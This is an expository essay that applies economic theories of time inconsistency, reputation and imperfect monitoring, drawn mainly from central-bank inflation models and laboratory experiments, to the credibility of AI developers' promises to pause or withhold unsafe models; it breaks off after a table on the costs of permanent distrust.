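# Reputation, observable outcomes and the credibility of AI safety decisions

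## How a promise can be believed when nothing enforces it

In economics, a promise is credible when others expect its maker to keep it because doing so will be in the maker's interest when the time comes. A contract can create that interest, since a court will punish a breach. But nobody can sue a central bank that promises 2% inflation and delivers 4%, yet firms and unions in many countries still expect inflation close to 2% when they sign wage agreements. Since the late 1970s, economists have worked out when such trust is reasonable. Much of their answer concerns reputation, which is what outsiders expect of a decision-maker based on what they have seen it do.

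Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, make promises with a similar structure. A developer says that it will not release a model until its safeguards are adequate. Months later the same developer judges whether they are, and it stands to earn a good deal if it decides that they are. Unlike inflation, safety is not a published number, so it is an open question how far developers can earn trust the way a central bank does.

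### What AI developers promise

The AI safety decisions discussed here are whether to start or continue training a model, whether to release it, and whether to pause. Developers usually make promises about these decisions in a safety framework, a published policy on which risks they will test for and what they will do when they find them.

Many frameworks rest on what a 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, calls if-then commitments: if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development until they are. In the primer's main example, X is the ability to coach a malicious user well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. A developer whose model can do this may release it only if a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice. It must also store the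 model where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. If it can do neither, it should not even keep the model.

The frameworks of that period varied in how firmly they committed developers to halting work. OpenAI graded models as low, medium, high or critical in four risk categories. It promised to release only those that scored medium or below after protections, and to stop developing any that scored critical. Anthropic promised to pause release and development as needed. Google DeepMind wrote that it would put work on hold "or implement additional protocols", which is much looser. Developers, including Anthropic, have since rewritten these documents, and their freedom to do so is part of why the promises are hard to believe.

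### Why the best plan stops being the best choice

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, gave the underlying problem its modern form. One of their examples is a flood plain. Suppose society is better off if nobody builds houses there, but once houses are built, dams and levees are worth their cost. The government announces that it will build no dams. People build houses anyway, because they can work out that the government will protect them once they have moved in. The announcement may have been sincere, since the plan was the best one at the time. Economists call it time inconsistency when the best plan announced today stops being the best choice once others have acted in reliance on it.

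Inflation works the same way, and here the arithmetic is short. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), the background paper to the two economists' Nobel prize, uses a relation between unemployment and surprise inflation:

u = u\* − α(π − πᵉ)

Here u is unemployment, u\* its normal level, π inflation and πᵉ the inflation that people expected when they set wages. Only a surprise moves unemployment. The policymaker dislikes inflation but would also like unemployment somewhat below normal, at ku\* with k less than 1, so it tries to keep this loss small:

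½(u − ku\*)² + ½γπ²

The weight γ measures how much the policymaker dislikes inflation, and π can be read as how far inflation is from the best rate, say 2%.

Suppose normal unemployment is 5%, the policymaker wants 4%, α is one half and γ is one quarter. If the bank keeps its promise and everyone expects it to, inflation is 2%, unemployment is 5% and the loss is 0.5. But if everyone expects 2%, the bank does better by delivering 3%, which lowers unemployment to 4.5% and the loss to 0.25. People can work this out too, so they expect 3%. The bank's best choice is then 3.5%, and if people expect 3.5%, it is 3.75%. The process settles at 4%, where the bank no longer gains from a surprise. Unemployment is back at 5%, inflation is twice the promised rate and the loss is 1. Discretion, which means choosing afresh each period without a binding rule or promise, therefore leaves everyone worse off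 than keeping the promise would have.

Kydland and Prescott stressed that their case against discretion did not assume policymakers who were "stupid or evil". The bank in the example wants what the public wants and takes the whole future into account, but it has no way to bind itself to meet the expectations it has encouraged when the time comes.

Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, names two conditions for the trap. Outsiders' expectations about future policy must affect what they do now, and their actions must have wider effects that the policymaker cares about. An AI developer plausibly meets both. Customers build products on its models, researchers agree to work for it, and legislators may put off regulating it, all partly because they believe what it has said about safeguards. Once they have acted, the developer has already received most of the benefit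 of its promise. If a model is then ready before its safeguards are, the developer can gain revenue and market position by releasing it anyway. The immediate gain from breaking a promise that others believe is called the temptation.

A developer's promise is harder to believe than that of the government in Kydland and Prescott's model. Their result was surprising because that government was benevolent. A developer has shareholders, whose interests may differ from the public's, and Stokey remarks that an incentive to mislead is no surprise where the parties' aims conflict. Much of the harm from an unsafe release would also fall on people who never dealt with the developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this among the reasons why companies may invest too little in safety.

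Unlike a central bank, an AI developer also has real rivals. According to the same report, a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors. In the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a stylised race. They became more likely to choose the unsafe option after a competitor had done so, and less likely when the maximum risk to themselves was high. Their measured taste for risk did not significantly predict unsafe choices once the analysis included the history of play and their position in the race. These results come from exploratory analyses of a simple game, so they are at most suggestive about companies, but they fit the view that caution depends on position as much as on character.

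### How lost trust can stand in for a court

A flood plain is settled only once, but central banks and AI developers face similar choices repeatedly, which can make their promises believable. A repeated game is a model in which the same situation recurs and each party can base its behaviour on what happened before. *The Economics of Trust and Reputation* (Cabral, 2005) gives about the simplest version. A seller can make a product that works, at a cost e, or one that does not, at no cost. A buyer will pay 1 for a working product but cannot tell before paying whether it works. If they meet only once, the seller has no reason to bear the cost. The buyer knows this and does not buy, even though both could have gained from the sale of a working product.

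Now let them meet every period, and suppose the buyer pays 1 each time until a product fails and never buys again after that. An honest seller earns 1 − e in every period. A cheat earns 1 today and nothing afterwards. To compare the two we need the seller's discount factor, written δ: the weight, between 0 and 1, that it puts on next period's gains and costs relative to this period's. The honest stream is worth (1 − e)/(1 − δ), so honesty pays whenever

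(1 − e)/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, that is, whenever δ ≥ e.

Suppose a seller charges 1 for a good that costs 0.6 to supply as promised, and a buyer who is cheated never returns. If the seller's discount factor is 0.9, honesty is worth 4 and cheating is worth 1, so the seller keeps its word. If the discount factor is 0.5, honesty is worth only 0.8, so the seller cheats. The buyer can therefore rely on the promise without a court, provided the buyer can leave and the seller cares enough about future sales. *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (Barro and Gordon, 1983) applies the same reasoning to central banks, with higher expected inflation as the penalty for a breach.

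For a developer, e is roughly the cost of safeguards and delay as a share of what trusting customers will pay, and it can jump when a rival is about to release. The discount factor can vary too. A developer that expects to sell models for decades should weigh the future heavily, but one that is running out of money, or believes that next year's leader will stay ahead permanently, has much less reason to.

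The belief in a decisive lead raises a further difficulty. Barro (1986), in *Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy with Incomplete Information*, points out that the reputation argument needs a horizon with no known end. In a known final period, the policymaker has no future trust to lose, and so cheats. Everyone foresees this, so good behaviour in the period before earns no trust, and the same reasoning removes the incentive to behave well in every earlier period. A developer that expects one particular model to settle the competition is in something like a final period.

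Patient players in a game that repeats without end can sustain trust, but they may never develop it. The folk theorem, a central result about repeated games, holds that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least what they could secure alone. Those outcomes include mutual distrust as well as mutual trust. If buyers expect bad products, the seller has no reason to make good ones, so the buyers turn out to be right every time.

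Rivals can also discipline one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms that each choose how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a fixed rate below the firms' top speed. When the leading AI model gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. Racing is the only equilibrium when that risk is low, restraint is the only one when it is high, and either can occur in between. Greater patience favours restraint, as it does for Cabral's seller. In some versions of the model, the threat of a future race also helps to keep development slow in the present.

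### Two things that "reputation" can mean

In Cabral's example, the buyer knows from the start that the seller is self-interested and learns nothing more about the seller's character. Reputation here is the buyer's expectation of good service, which lasts because both sides expect it to end with the first failure. Mailath and Samuelson (2013) observe in *Reputations in Repeated Games* that in such models, a long record of good service gives customers no reason to expect better service than they did on the first day.

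In everyday speech, "reputation" usually means a belief about what someone is like. Economists model this by assuming that outsiders are unsure which type of decision-maker they face. In Mailath and Samuelson's example, a firm chooses high or low effort and faces a new customer in each period, who will order a customised product only if high effort seems at least as likely as low. Nearly all firms are ordinary profit-seekers, but a few always make the effort, whatever it costs them. A customer who expected low effort but sees high effort must then think it more likely that the firm is one of those few. An ordinary firm that is patient enough can therefore build a reputation by acting like them, at some cost in the early periods while customers are still doubtful.

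Barro applied the idea to central banks. Let a be the probability, in the public's eyes, that the policymaker is truly committed to low inflation, and let p be the probability that an uncommitted one would imitate it this period. After a period of low inflation the public revises a to

a / (a + (1 − a)p).

If the public initially sees a 10% chance that the policymaker is committed (a), and an uncommitted policymaker would keep inflation low half the time (p), one period of low inflation raises the 10% to about 18%. A single period of high inflation drops it to zero, because the committed type never inflates. In Barro's model, the uncommitted policymaker imitates the committed type for a while because it benefits from low expected inflation, then exploits those expectations by inflating.

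If an uncommitted developer is certain to imitate a committed one, so that p equals 1, good behaviour leaves the probability of commitment unchanged. It is evidence of commitment only when an uncommitted developer might have behaved worse. An if-then commitment requires little until a model reaches the dangerous capability, so committed and uncommitted developers will behave in much the same way until then. Even years of compliance before that point are weak evidence that a developer will keep its promise.

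Cabral proposes using "trust" for expecting someone to do something and "reputation" for believing that someone has certain qualities. Most writers use "reputation" for both. The two can operate together, as when a broken promise ends a cooperative arrangement and also changes what people believe about whoever broke it.

### What reputation needs

On either meaning, reputation can support a promise only if the promise is clear enough for people to recognise a breach, some audience can see the breach, and the decision-maker loses something as a result. An audience here means those whose trust the decision-maker wants and who could impose that loss, such as customers, staff, investors, governments or rivals.

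Kydland and Prescott recommended rules simple enough that it is "obvious when a policymaker deviates from the policy". A 2% target passes that test fairly well, but a promise of "adequate safeguards" passes only if the developer has said in advance what would count as inadequate. A clause that allows unspecified "additional protocols" in place of a pause is very hard to violate. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on the eight commitments that the US government obtained from them in 2023. Companies did especially poorly on securing model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and on third-party reporting. The study similarly recommended defining future commitments clearly and giving the public a way to verify them.

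A developer can break even a clear promise in private. In Stokey's model, a policymaker's ability to keep a reputation depends on how well the public can observe its actions. Cabral's buyer discovers a bad product at once because it fails, but an AI model released with weak safeguards may work well for every customer who tries it. Secrecy also affects rivals. When Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide new capabilities for a fixed time before deployment, restraint became harder to sustain because a firm could build a larger lead before the other could respond.

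An audience that sees a breach must also respond to it. Customers may not mind a broken promise if it gets them a better model sooner. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a critical assessment of AI governance, describes a worse possibility, in which one laboratory weakens its standards and market pressure pushes its competitors to follow rather than punish it. This is more a judgement about incentives than a measurement, but if it is right, the developer that keeps its promise loses out. Cabral adds that the penalty must be hard to escape, because a seller who can cheaply start again under a new name has little to fear from ruining the old one. This is probably a minor worry for frontier developers, since starting one is so expensive.

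### Whether it matters who decides

Economists' other main answer to time inconsistency is to give the decision to someone who is less tempted. The Royal Swedish Academy's paper recounts Kenneth Rogoff's 1985 proposal to hand monetary policy to an independent central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. In the example above, doubling γ lowers inflation from 4% to 3%, so the right appointment reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Central bank independence*, Bailey (2026), Governor of the Bank of England, describes delegation as a commitment device in which the government sets an inflation target and the bank is accountable for meeting it.

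An insulated safety body could play this part for AI. It might be a committee of the developer's board with a veto over releases, or a public agency outside the company. Such a body would have the advantage of not earning revenue from an early release. But it would still make its promises before the hard cases arrived, and decide those cases under pressure from whoever appoints and funds it. If it approved one unready model to avoid conflict, it would break its promise just as a chief executive chasing sales would, and outsiders who cannot see the test results could not detect the breach in either case.

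## Why reputation can hold down inflation that everyone can see

Statistical agencies publish the inflation rate every month, so a central bank that breaks a promise about inflation cannot hide the breach for long. In the 1983 paper that introduced reputation into this subject, Barro and Gordon showed that when the public can see inflation, a central bank's fear of losing the public's trust can hold it far below the level that discretion would produce. Their model is short enough to work through in full, and doing so shows how heavily the result depends on people noticing a breach soon.

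### What the bank gains from a surprise

In each period the central bank bears a cost z:

z = (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

As before, π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected. Setting the best inflation rate to zero keeps the algebra short. The first term is the harm from inflation, which is scaled by a and grows faster as inflation rises. The second term is the benefit of a surprise, worth b for every point of inflation above what people expected.

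The benefit may be lower unemployment, as in the earlier example, or money for the government. A government repays most of its debt in fixed sums, and unexpected inflation makes those sums worth less. Barro and Gordon put the US public debt in 1981 at around $1 trillion, so one percentage point of surprise inflation saved the government about $10 billion. The Federal Reserve's total revenue from creating money that year was about $8 billion.

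Suppose a is 1 and b is 10. Under discretion, the bank takes people's expectations as given. An extra point of inflation does harm of aπ and brings a benefit of b, so the bank raises inflation until the two are equal, at π = b/a, or 10%. People can work this out, so they expect 10%. The bank therefore surprises nobody, gets no benefit, and suffers a loss of b²/2a, or 50.

If the bank could bind itself to zero inflation, people would expect zero and there would be no harm. But if people expect zero and the bank is free to choose, it will again choose 10%. The harm is still 50, but the benefit from the surprise is now 100, so the bank has a net gain of 50.

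| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Cost to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | 10% | 10% | 50 |
| Promise of zero, kept | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Promise of zero, broken | 0% | 10% | −50 |

The temptation to break a promise of zero inflation is therefore 50.

### What the bank loses afterwards

Barro and Gordon assume that people believe the bank's promise as long as last period's inflation was what they had expected. If the bank breaks its promise, they expect 10% inflation for one period. The bank's best choice is then to deliver 10%, which matches their forecast, so they trust the bank again in the following period.

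A breach therefore raises the bank's loss in the next period from zero to 50. Barro and Gordon write the discount factor as q. If q is 0.9, the loss is worth 45 today. They call this discounted loss enforcement, and it is smaller than the temptation of 50. The bank would cheat, and people know that it would, so they never believe a promise of zero inflation.

They may believe a less ambitious promise. A bank that has promised 3% gains less by jumping to 10% than one that has promised zero. It also has less to lose, but for low promised rates the temptation shrinks faster than the enforcement does. For a promised rate π the two are:

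temptation = (a/2)(b/a − π)²

enforcement = q(a/2)[(b/a)² − π²]

Setting them equal and dividing both sides by (a/2)(b/a − π) leaves b/a − π = q(b/a + π). The lowest rate that the bank can credibly promise is therefore

π = (b/a)(1 − q)/(1 + q).

In the example this is 10 × 0.1/1.9, or about 0.53%. At that rate temptation and enforcement are both about 44.9, and the bank's cost in each period is about 0.14, compared with 50 under discretion. Reputation alone therefore removes nearly all of the cost, even though the penalty lasts only one period. This is the strongest form of the case for reputation.

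Reputation holds down inflation less when the bank is less patient. When q is close to zero, the lowest credible rate is close to the 10% that occurs under discretion. Barro and Gordon expect q to be low in wartime, which would help explain why wars bring inflation.

The benefit of surprise inflation also varies, and is larger in a war or a recession. Barro and Gordon extend the model to a bank that promises low inflation on average but allows itself more in emergencies. To keep average expectations low, the bank must in ordinary times deliver less inflation than people expect, even if that causes a recession. It builds up credibility when doing so does little harm and uses it when a surprise is most valuable. This works only because everyone in the model learns afterwards how large the benefit was, and so can tell an agreed exception from a breach. A developer that reserved the right to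 relax its safeguards in an emergency would likewise need outsiders who could check that the emergency had happened.

### How long a breach can go unanswered

Barro and Gordon define a period as the time the bank can benefit from cheating before people respond, rather than as a set number of months or years. If wage-setters and lenders take five years to adjust instead of one, a period lasts five years, and the penalty starts five years after the breach. With an annual discount factor of 0.9, q falls from 0.9 to 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and the lowest credible inflation rate rises from 0.53% to about 2.6%.

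This calculation is not in Barro and Gordon's paper, but it follows from their formula, as do the other figures here:

| Years before people respond | q | Lowest credible inflation | Cost as a share of the cost under discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 2.6% | 7% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 4.8% | 23% |

The table uses Barro and Gordon's assumption that distrust lasts as long as the cheating did. If people took five years to respond and then distrusted the bank for only one, the lowest inflation rate it could credibly promise would be about 7.5%.

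A longer memory has the opposite effect. If people never again trusted a bank that cheated, it could credibly promise zero inflation whenever q was at least one half. At 0.9 a year, q drops below one half once a breach can go unanswered for more than about six and a half years. With a delay that long, even permanent distrust would come too late to make the promise credible.

This is probably the most important part of the model for AI safety. A developer that quietly weakens its safeguards starts to gain when it releases an AI system, and it loses nothing until outsiders find out. If that takes years, and the developer is mainly worried about the next release, the later loss will have little effect on what it does now.

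### Punishment that nobody has to organise

A union that expects 10% inflation after a breach asks for higher wages because its members would otherwise lose purchasing power, and a lender asks for higher interest for the same reason. The central bank is worse off as a result, but people do not raise their forecasts to discipline it, and they do not need to coordinate.

*Reputational Constraints on Monetary Policy* (Rogoff, 1986) describes members of the public as "expectations takers". Each of them is too small to affect inflation and can only try to forecast it correctly. Someone who kept trusting the bank after everyone else had stopped would be wrong about inflation and worse off for it, as would someone who stopped trusting it too early. So when each person makes their best forecast, the combined effect across the economy is to punish the bank.

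Most other penalties are harder to bring about. In a consumer boycott, for example, each customer gives up a product they want, while everyone benefits if the company behaves better. Each customer would rather leave the boycotting to others, so the boycott may never happen.

An AI developer faces some penalties that customers impose by protecting themselves and others that somebody would have to organise. A business that fears a model will leak its data or fail at a critical moment protects itself by switching to a competitor, much as the union protects itself against inflation. But if the danger is that a stranger will use the model to build a weapon, switching does not make the business safer. Somebody else would have to organise the penalty, perhaps a legislature or a group of employees prepared to resign, and the developer may reasonably doubt that anyone will.

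### When the public does not know whom it faces

Barro later used reputation in its other sense, a belief about whether the policymaker is truly committed to low inflation, as David Backus and John Driffill had done a year earlier. This kind of reputation works even when the game has a known end, and the model can have a single equilibrium, while the 1983 model had many.

In Barro's version, the policymaker serves a term of known length. With the same a and b and a discount rate of 10% per period, the uncommitted policymaker keeps inflation at zero with certainty for most of a long term. People expect zero inflation and learn nothing about which type of policymaker they have.

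As the end approaches, the uncommitted policymaker starts to inflate with some probability in each period, and in the last period it inflates for certain. It cannot pick a date in advance. If people knew that an uncommitted policymaker would inflate this period, zero inflation would convince them that their policymaker was committed, and an uncommitted one would do better to wait another period and surprise them completely. The equilibrium probabilities make it indifferent between inflating now and inflating next period.

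This requires little initial trust. By Barro's formula, if the public sees only a 1% chance that the policymaker is committed, a nine-period term is enough to guarantee good behaviour at the beginning. But the policymaker must also be patient, because an uncommitted policymaker with a discount factor of one half or less never pretends to be committed. The same limit applies to permanent distrust in the simpler model.

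Late in the term, as long as inflation stays at zero, people become more confident that the policymaker is committed. In the example, they put the chance at about 17%, 30% and 55% at the start of the last three periods. But an uncommitted policymaker also becomes more likely to inflate. The two effects cancel out, so expected inflation stays at 4.5%, a failure to fall that Barro called "puzzling".

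A policymaker who really is committed also suffers a large loss. If they deliver zero inflation when people expect 4.5%, inflation is unexpectedly low period after period, which in practice may mean a recession. With these numbers, the loss is 45 in each period, nearly as much as the 50 under discretion.

Rogoff also points out that the results of these models depend heavily on the public's initial beliefs, which nobody explains, and on the nature of the committed type. Barro's committed type is in effect a robot that never inflates. John Vickers instead considered a tough policymaker who chooses freely but dislikes inflation more than others do. Such a policymaker can build a reputation without a long record of low inflation. It conspicuously drives prices down for a time, which a weaker policymaker would find so painful that it would rather reveal its weakness than do the same.

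### No account of how people settle on the good outcome

In the 1983 model, the lowest inflation rate that the bank can credibly promise is 0.53%, but any higher rate up to 10% can also last. If people expect 6% and will respond to any other rate by expecting 10%, the bank's best choice is to deliver 6%. To settle which rate occurs, Barro and Gordon let the bank announce a rate at the start and assume that the public goes along with it.

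Rogoff is "extremely uncomfortable" with that step. Governments have obvious reasons to make false announcements, and he doubts that people pay much attention to statements without concrete measures behind them. People would also have to agree on how long to distrust a bank that cheats, and Barro and Gordon admit they cannot say what determines that length. The severity of the response is also open, and Rogoff shows that if people briefly expected inflation above 10% after a breach, the bank could credibly promise a lower rate than in Barro and Gordon's version.

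He finds it especially implausible that people in the model react to a tiny breach exactly as they would to a huge one. Any departure from the promised rate raises their inflation expectations to 10%. He suggests that if expectations rose only in proportion to the breach, there might be far fewer equilibria, but some of the good ones might also disappear.

He concluded that these models "replace a cooperation problem with a coordination problem", because they show that trust can last but not how it would begin. He therefore thought it premature to tell governments that they could do without legal limits on monetary policy. The objection seems at least as serious for AI safety, where people would have to agree on what counts as a breach before they could agree on how to respond to one.

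### A laboratory test

When a theory allows many outcomes, researchers can run experiments to see which ones people reach. Duffy and Heinemann (2021) did this for a version of the Barro-Gordon model in *Central bank reputation, cheap talk and transparency as substitutes for commitment*. Their main experiments had 480 participants, mostly students, in Berlin and Pittsburgh.

Participants played in groups of five, one as the central banker and four as the public. The instructions described containers of water, so that participants' opinions about economics wouldn't affect their play. The first container stood for unemployment and the second for inflation. Each member of the public forecast how much water would end up in the second container, and earned more the closer they came. The computer added their average forecast to the first container. The banker then saw that average and decided how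 much water to move from the first container to the second. A random extra amount also flowed across.

The banker earned the most with 120 units in the first container and 40 in the second. But the first held 140 on average before the forecast was added, so the banker was always tempted to move more water than the public expected. After each round, the game continued with probability 5/6, which has the same effect as a discount factor of 5/6. When a game ended, the computer formed new groups and chose new bankers.

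In one treatment, the public saw the banker's choice before forecasting, which in effect bound the banker to it. In the basic discretionary treatment, only reputation could restrain the banker. The ideal level of inflation was 40, and theory predicts 80 for a banker who ignores the future.

| Treatment | Average inflation |
|---|---|
| Banker committed in advance | 45.1 |
| Discretion | 74.8 |
| Discretion, banker announces an intention first | 69.4 |
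| Discretion, public sees the banker's choice afterwards | 78.6 |
| Discretion, announcement and later disclosure | 77.9 |
| Discretion, committee of three bankers | 66.8 |

Reputation did very little to hold down inflation. *Central Bank Reputation, Cheap Talk and Transparency as Substitutes for Commitment* (Duffy and Heinemann, 2018), an earlier draft of the same paper, gives a scale for interpreting the results. On that scale, inflation was about seven percentage points above target under discretion and one point above it under commitment. Bankers achieved about 64% of the best possible result under discretion and 90% under commitment.

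Impatience does not explain the failure. The draft also calculates how patient a banker must be for the good outcome to be an equilibrium, if the public would never again trust a banker who cheated. A discount factor of 0.25 is enough when the public can see the banker's choices, and 0.8 is enough when it cannot. The experiment used about 0.83, so trust was possible in every treatment, but most groups failed to reach it, much as Rogoff had feared.

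Disclosure made no significant difference either. In the basic treatment, the public saw final inflation but could not tell how much of it the banker had caused and how much was chance. Showing the public exactly what the banker had done removed that uncertainty, but average inflation was no lower. The public may need to see a breach for reputation to work, but this evidence suggests that seeing it is far from enough.

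Announcements helped for a while. In the first fifteen rounds, bankers who could announce their intentions achieved about 91% of the best possible result. In the last fifteen they achieved 73%, because they had begun to move more water and the public trusted them less. For every extra unit a banker announced, people raised their forecasts by about 0.4 units when they could not check past announcements, but by only about 0.2 when they could. Announcements therefore affected forecasts more when people could not verify them, which is a reason to be cautious about unverified promises from AI developers.

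Duffy and Heinemann tested the committees later, with 56 students in California. The committees did slightly better than single bankers, but only one of the eight came close to the ideal outcome.

Duffy and Heinemann describe a more successful experiment, a 2003 study by Jasmina Arifovic and Thomas Sargent. Three-quarters of its sessions reached the good outcome, though some later slipped back. Duffy and Heinemann suspect the results differed because Arifovic and Sargent's policymakers acted without seeing the public's forecasts, and so could not deliberately set inflation above them. Real central banks consult forecasts before they act, so the later experiment is more realistic in that respect.

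In other respects, the experiment made it hard for reputation to work. Games lasted six rounds on average, or about twelve years on the draft's scale, and then the banker changed. The participants were students who were new to the problem, and none inherited a record from a predecessor. Duffy and Heinemann trust the comparison between treatments more than the exact numbers, and they accept that real central bankers who understand the temptation might learn to resist it.

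### What central banks' own records add

Data from real central banks are more favorable to the theory. *Monetary Policy without an Anchor* (Bocola, Dovis and colleagues, 2025) builds on the models of Barro and of Backus and Driffill. In its version, people do not know whether the central bank is a "hawk", which cares a great deal about inflation, or a "dove", which cares less, and they learn from its interest rate decisions. A bank with a weak reputation therefore has a reason to raise rates sharply when inflation threatens. This hurts the economy in the short run but makes people more confident that the bank is a hawk.

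To test whether expectations respond in this way, Bocola and colleagues measured how they changed around central bank meetings. In Brazil, an unexpected rise of one percentage point in the interest rate lowered the inflation that markets expected five to ten years ahead by 0.40 points. In a survey of forecasters, expected inflation four years ahead fell by 0.16 points. In the United States and the euro area, such surprises had no clear effect on expectations five or more years ahead. One would expect this if people there had already made up their minds about the central bank and people in Brazil had not.

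Brazil's central bank began raising rates in March 2021, more than a year before the United States and the euro area. In the model fitted to Brazilian data, this early move considerably strengthened the bank's reputation and made later inflation easier to control. Bocola and colleagues also cite Emi Nakamura, Venance Riblier and Jón Steinsson, who studied the inflation that followed the Covid pandemic. They found that central banks with low average inflation over the previous thirty years tended to raise rates less aggressively, apparently because people trusted them to bring inflation down anyway.

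This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reputation. The Brazilian gain is a model estimate from a paper its authors still call preliminary. Countries with a long record of low inflation may also have stronger legal protection for their central banks, which could explain some of the trust. The evidence does suggest that a useful reputation can take decades of published results to build. In Bocola and colleagues' model, the public also has to learn slowly for the model to match the data. A central bank can at least follow its progress, since surveys and bond prices show within days or weeks whether people believe it. An AI developer that withholds a model for safety reasons has no comparable way to find out whether doing so has earned it trust.

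## What happens when outsiders cannot tell a broken promise from bad luck

In Barro and Gordon's model, the public sees the inflation rate and knows at once whether the central bank has kept its promise. Real central banks don't fully control inflation, and they sometimes have good reasons, which nobody else can see, for doing something that looks like a breach. Economists call it imperfect monitoring when outsiders see only a noisy or partial sign of what the decision-maker did. Reputation can still work in these conditions, but people miss some breaches and stop trusting some policymakers who did nothing wrong.

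### A forecast that nobody can check

Canzoneri (1985), in *Monetary policy games and the role of private information*, analysed a familiar dispute that arises when the money supply grows faster than the Federal Reserve had planned. The Fed says that people want to hold more money, so it has supplied more to keep prices stable. Its critics say it is raising inflation to increase employment. Canzoneri points out that the critics cannot verify the Fed's explanation, because its forecast of money demand is private.

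Oh and Garfinkel's *Strategic Considerations in Monetary Policy with Private Information* works through a close variant of this model. Inflation equals the growth of the money supply minus the growth in demand for money. A central bank that wants 2% inflation and expects demand to grow by 3% should let the money supply grow by 5%. Suppose it instead claims to expect demand to grow by 5% and lets the money supply grow by 7%. If demand does grow by 3%, inflation is 4%, output rises for a while, and the bank blames its forecast. People find out how much demand grew, but never what the bank had expected, so they can't tell the lie from an honest mistake.

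A law requiring the bank to follow its own forecast would not help, because the bank could obey it and still overstate the forecast. People understand this, so they ignore the announcement and expect the same high inflation as under discretion. The bank could instead let the money supply grow at a constant rate. Anyone could check this, but the bank could then no longer offset changes in demand that it foresees. Oh and Garfinkel show that a bank bound by such a rule can still share some of what it knows. It cannot credibly announce a precise forecast, but it can credibly announce that its forecast lies in the upper or lower part of a range, because a false announcement would move people's expectations further than the bank wants.

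When an AI developer reports that its internal tests showed a model was safe enough to release, it is in much the same position as the Fed. If the model later causes harm, outsiders learn about the harm but not whether the tests had revealed the risk.

### Losing trust when the numbers look bad enough

An audience that cannot see conduct can still respond to outcomes. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models how such responses could hold a cartel together. The members agree to restrict their output to keep the price high. Each sees the market price but not what the others produce, so it cannot tell whether a low price means that somebody cheated or that demand was weak. In the model, the firms cooperate as long as the price stays above a threshold. If it falls below, they all compete for a set number of periods, then cooperate again.

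In equilibrium no firm cheats, and every firm knows that, so weak demand sets off every price war. The firms must still start a price war when prices are low. If they excused low prices whenever they believed everyone had been honest, cheating would go unpunished and the cartel would collapse.

The public could treat a central bank the same way and stop trusting it whenever inflation rises above some threshold. Suppose inflation averages 2% under an honest bank and 5% under one that cheats, and varies randomly around that average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of two percentage points.

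| People stop trusting the bank if inflation exceeds | Share of breaches caught | Share of honest periods punished | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 69% | 16% | 4 |
| 5% | 50% | 7% | 7 |
| 6% | 31% | 2% | 14 |
| 8% | 7% | 0.1% | 49 |

If outsiders set a low threshold for judging that a bank broke its promise, they catch most breaches but often condemn an honest bank. Raising the threshold makes that mistake rare, but they then miss most breaches. Only better information would reduce both errors at once.

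### What poor detection does to a promise

Barro and Gordon's example can show how much the missed breaches matter. They did not consider this case themselves, so the formulas and figures here are an extension of their model. Let p be the probability that people notice a breach, and suppose for now that they never suspect an honest bank. The temptation to cheat is the same as before, because the bank enjoys the surprise whether or not anyone works out what it did. But the bank now suffers the penalty only with probability p, so enforcement falls from q(a/2)[(b/a)² − π²] to pq(a/2)[(b/a)² − π²]. Setting temptation equal to enforcement gives the lowest rate that the bank can credibly promise:

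π = (b/a)(1 − pq)/(1 + pq)

As before, b/a is 10% and the discount factor q is 0.9. If people always notice a breach, the lowest inflation the bank can credibly promise is 0.53%. If they notice half of all breaches, it rises to 3.8%, and if they notice one in ten, to 8.3%, which is not much better than the 10% that occurs with no promise.

People could compensate for the breaches they miss by punishing the ones they notice more harshly, just as a heavy fine can deter an offence that the police seldom detect. The harshest response in this model is never to trust the bank again. The bank then loses the same amount in every later period. This multiplies the penalty by 1/(1 − q), or ten, so pq/(1 − q) replaces pq in the formula.

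| Chance that people notice a breach | Lowest credible inflation if distrust lasts one period | Lowest credible inflation if distrust is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.53% | 0% |
| 50% | 3.8% | 0% |
| 10% | 8.3% | 0.53% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 9.98% | 9.8% |

The reply is right when detection is moderately poor. With permanent distrust, a one-in-ten chance of being noticed restrains the bank exactly as well as certain detection followed by one period of distrust. But at one in a thousand, the lowest credible rate is 9.8%, and the promise is worth almost nothing. Bringing the rate back down to 0.53% would take a penalty a hundred times larger, and the public has no penalty larger than permanent distrust.

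A more patient bank would do better. With a discount factor of 0.999 instead of 0.9, permanent distrust could support a promise of nearly zero inflation even at one in a thousand. That much patience is a lot to expect from a central bank whose governor serves a limited term, and even more to expect from a company in a race.

### Why permanent distrust is expensive

These figures make harsh punishment look better than it is, because they assume that people never suspect an honest bank. Suppose people notice half of all breaches but also wrongly see a breach in one out of every twenty honest periods. If distrust is permanent, a bank that never cheats will lose the public's trust after twenty periods on average, and has about an 8% chance of still being trusted after fifty.

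The last column shows the bank's average loss per period under each response, using the same extension of Barro and Gordon's model. Later periods count for less in the average. Under discretion, the loss is 50.

| How long distrust lasts | Lowest credible inflation | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 4.4% | 11.5 |
| 2 periods | 1.7% | 5.3 |
| 3 periods | 0.1% | 5.4 |
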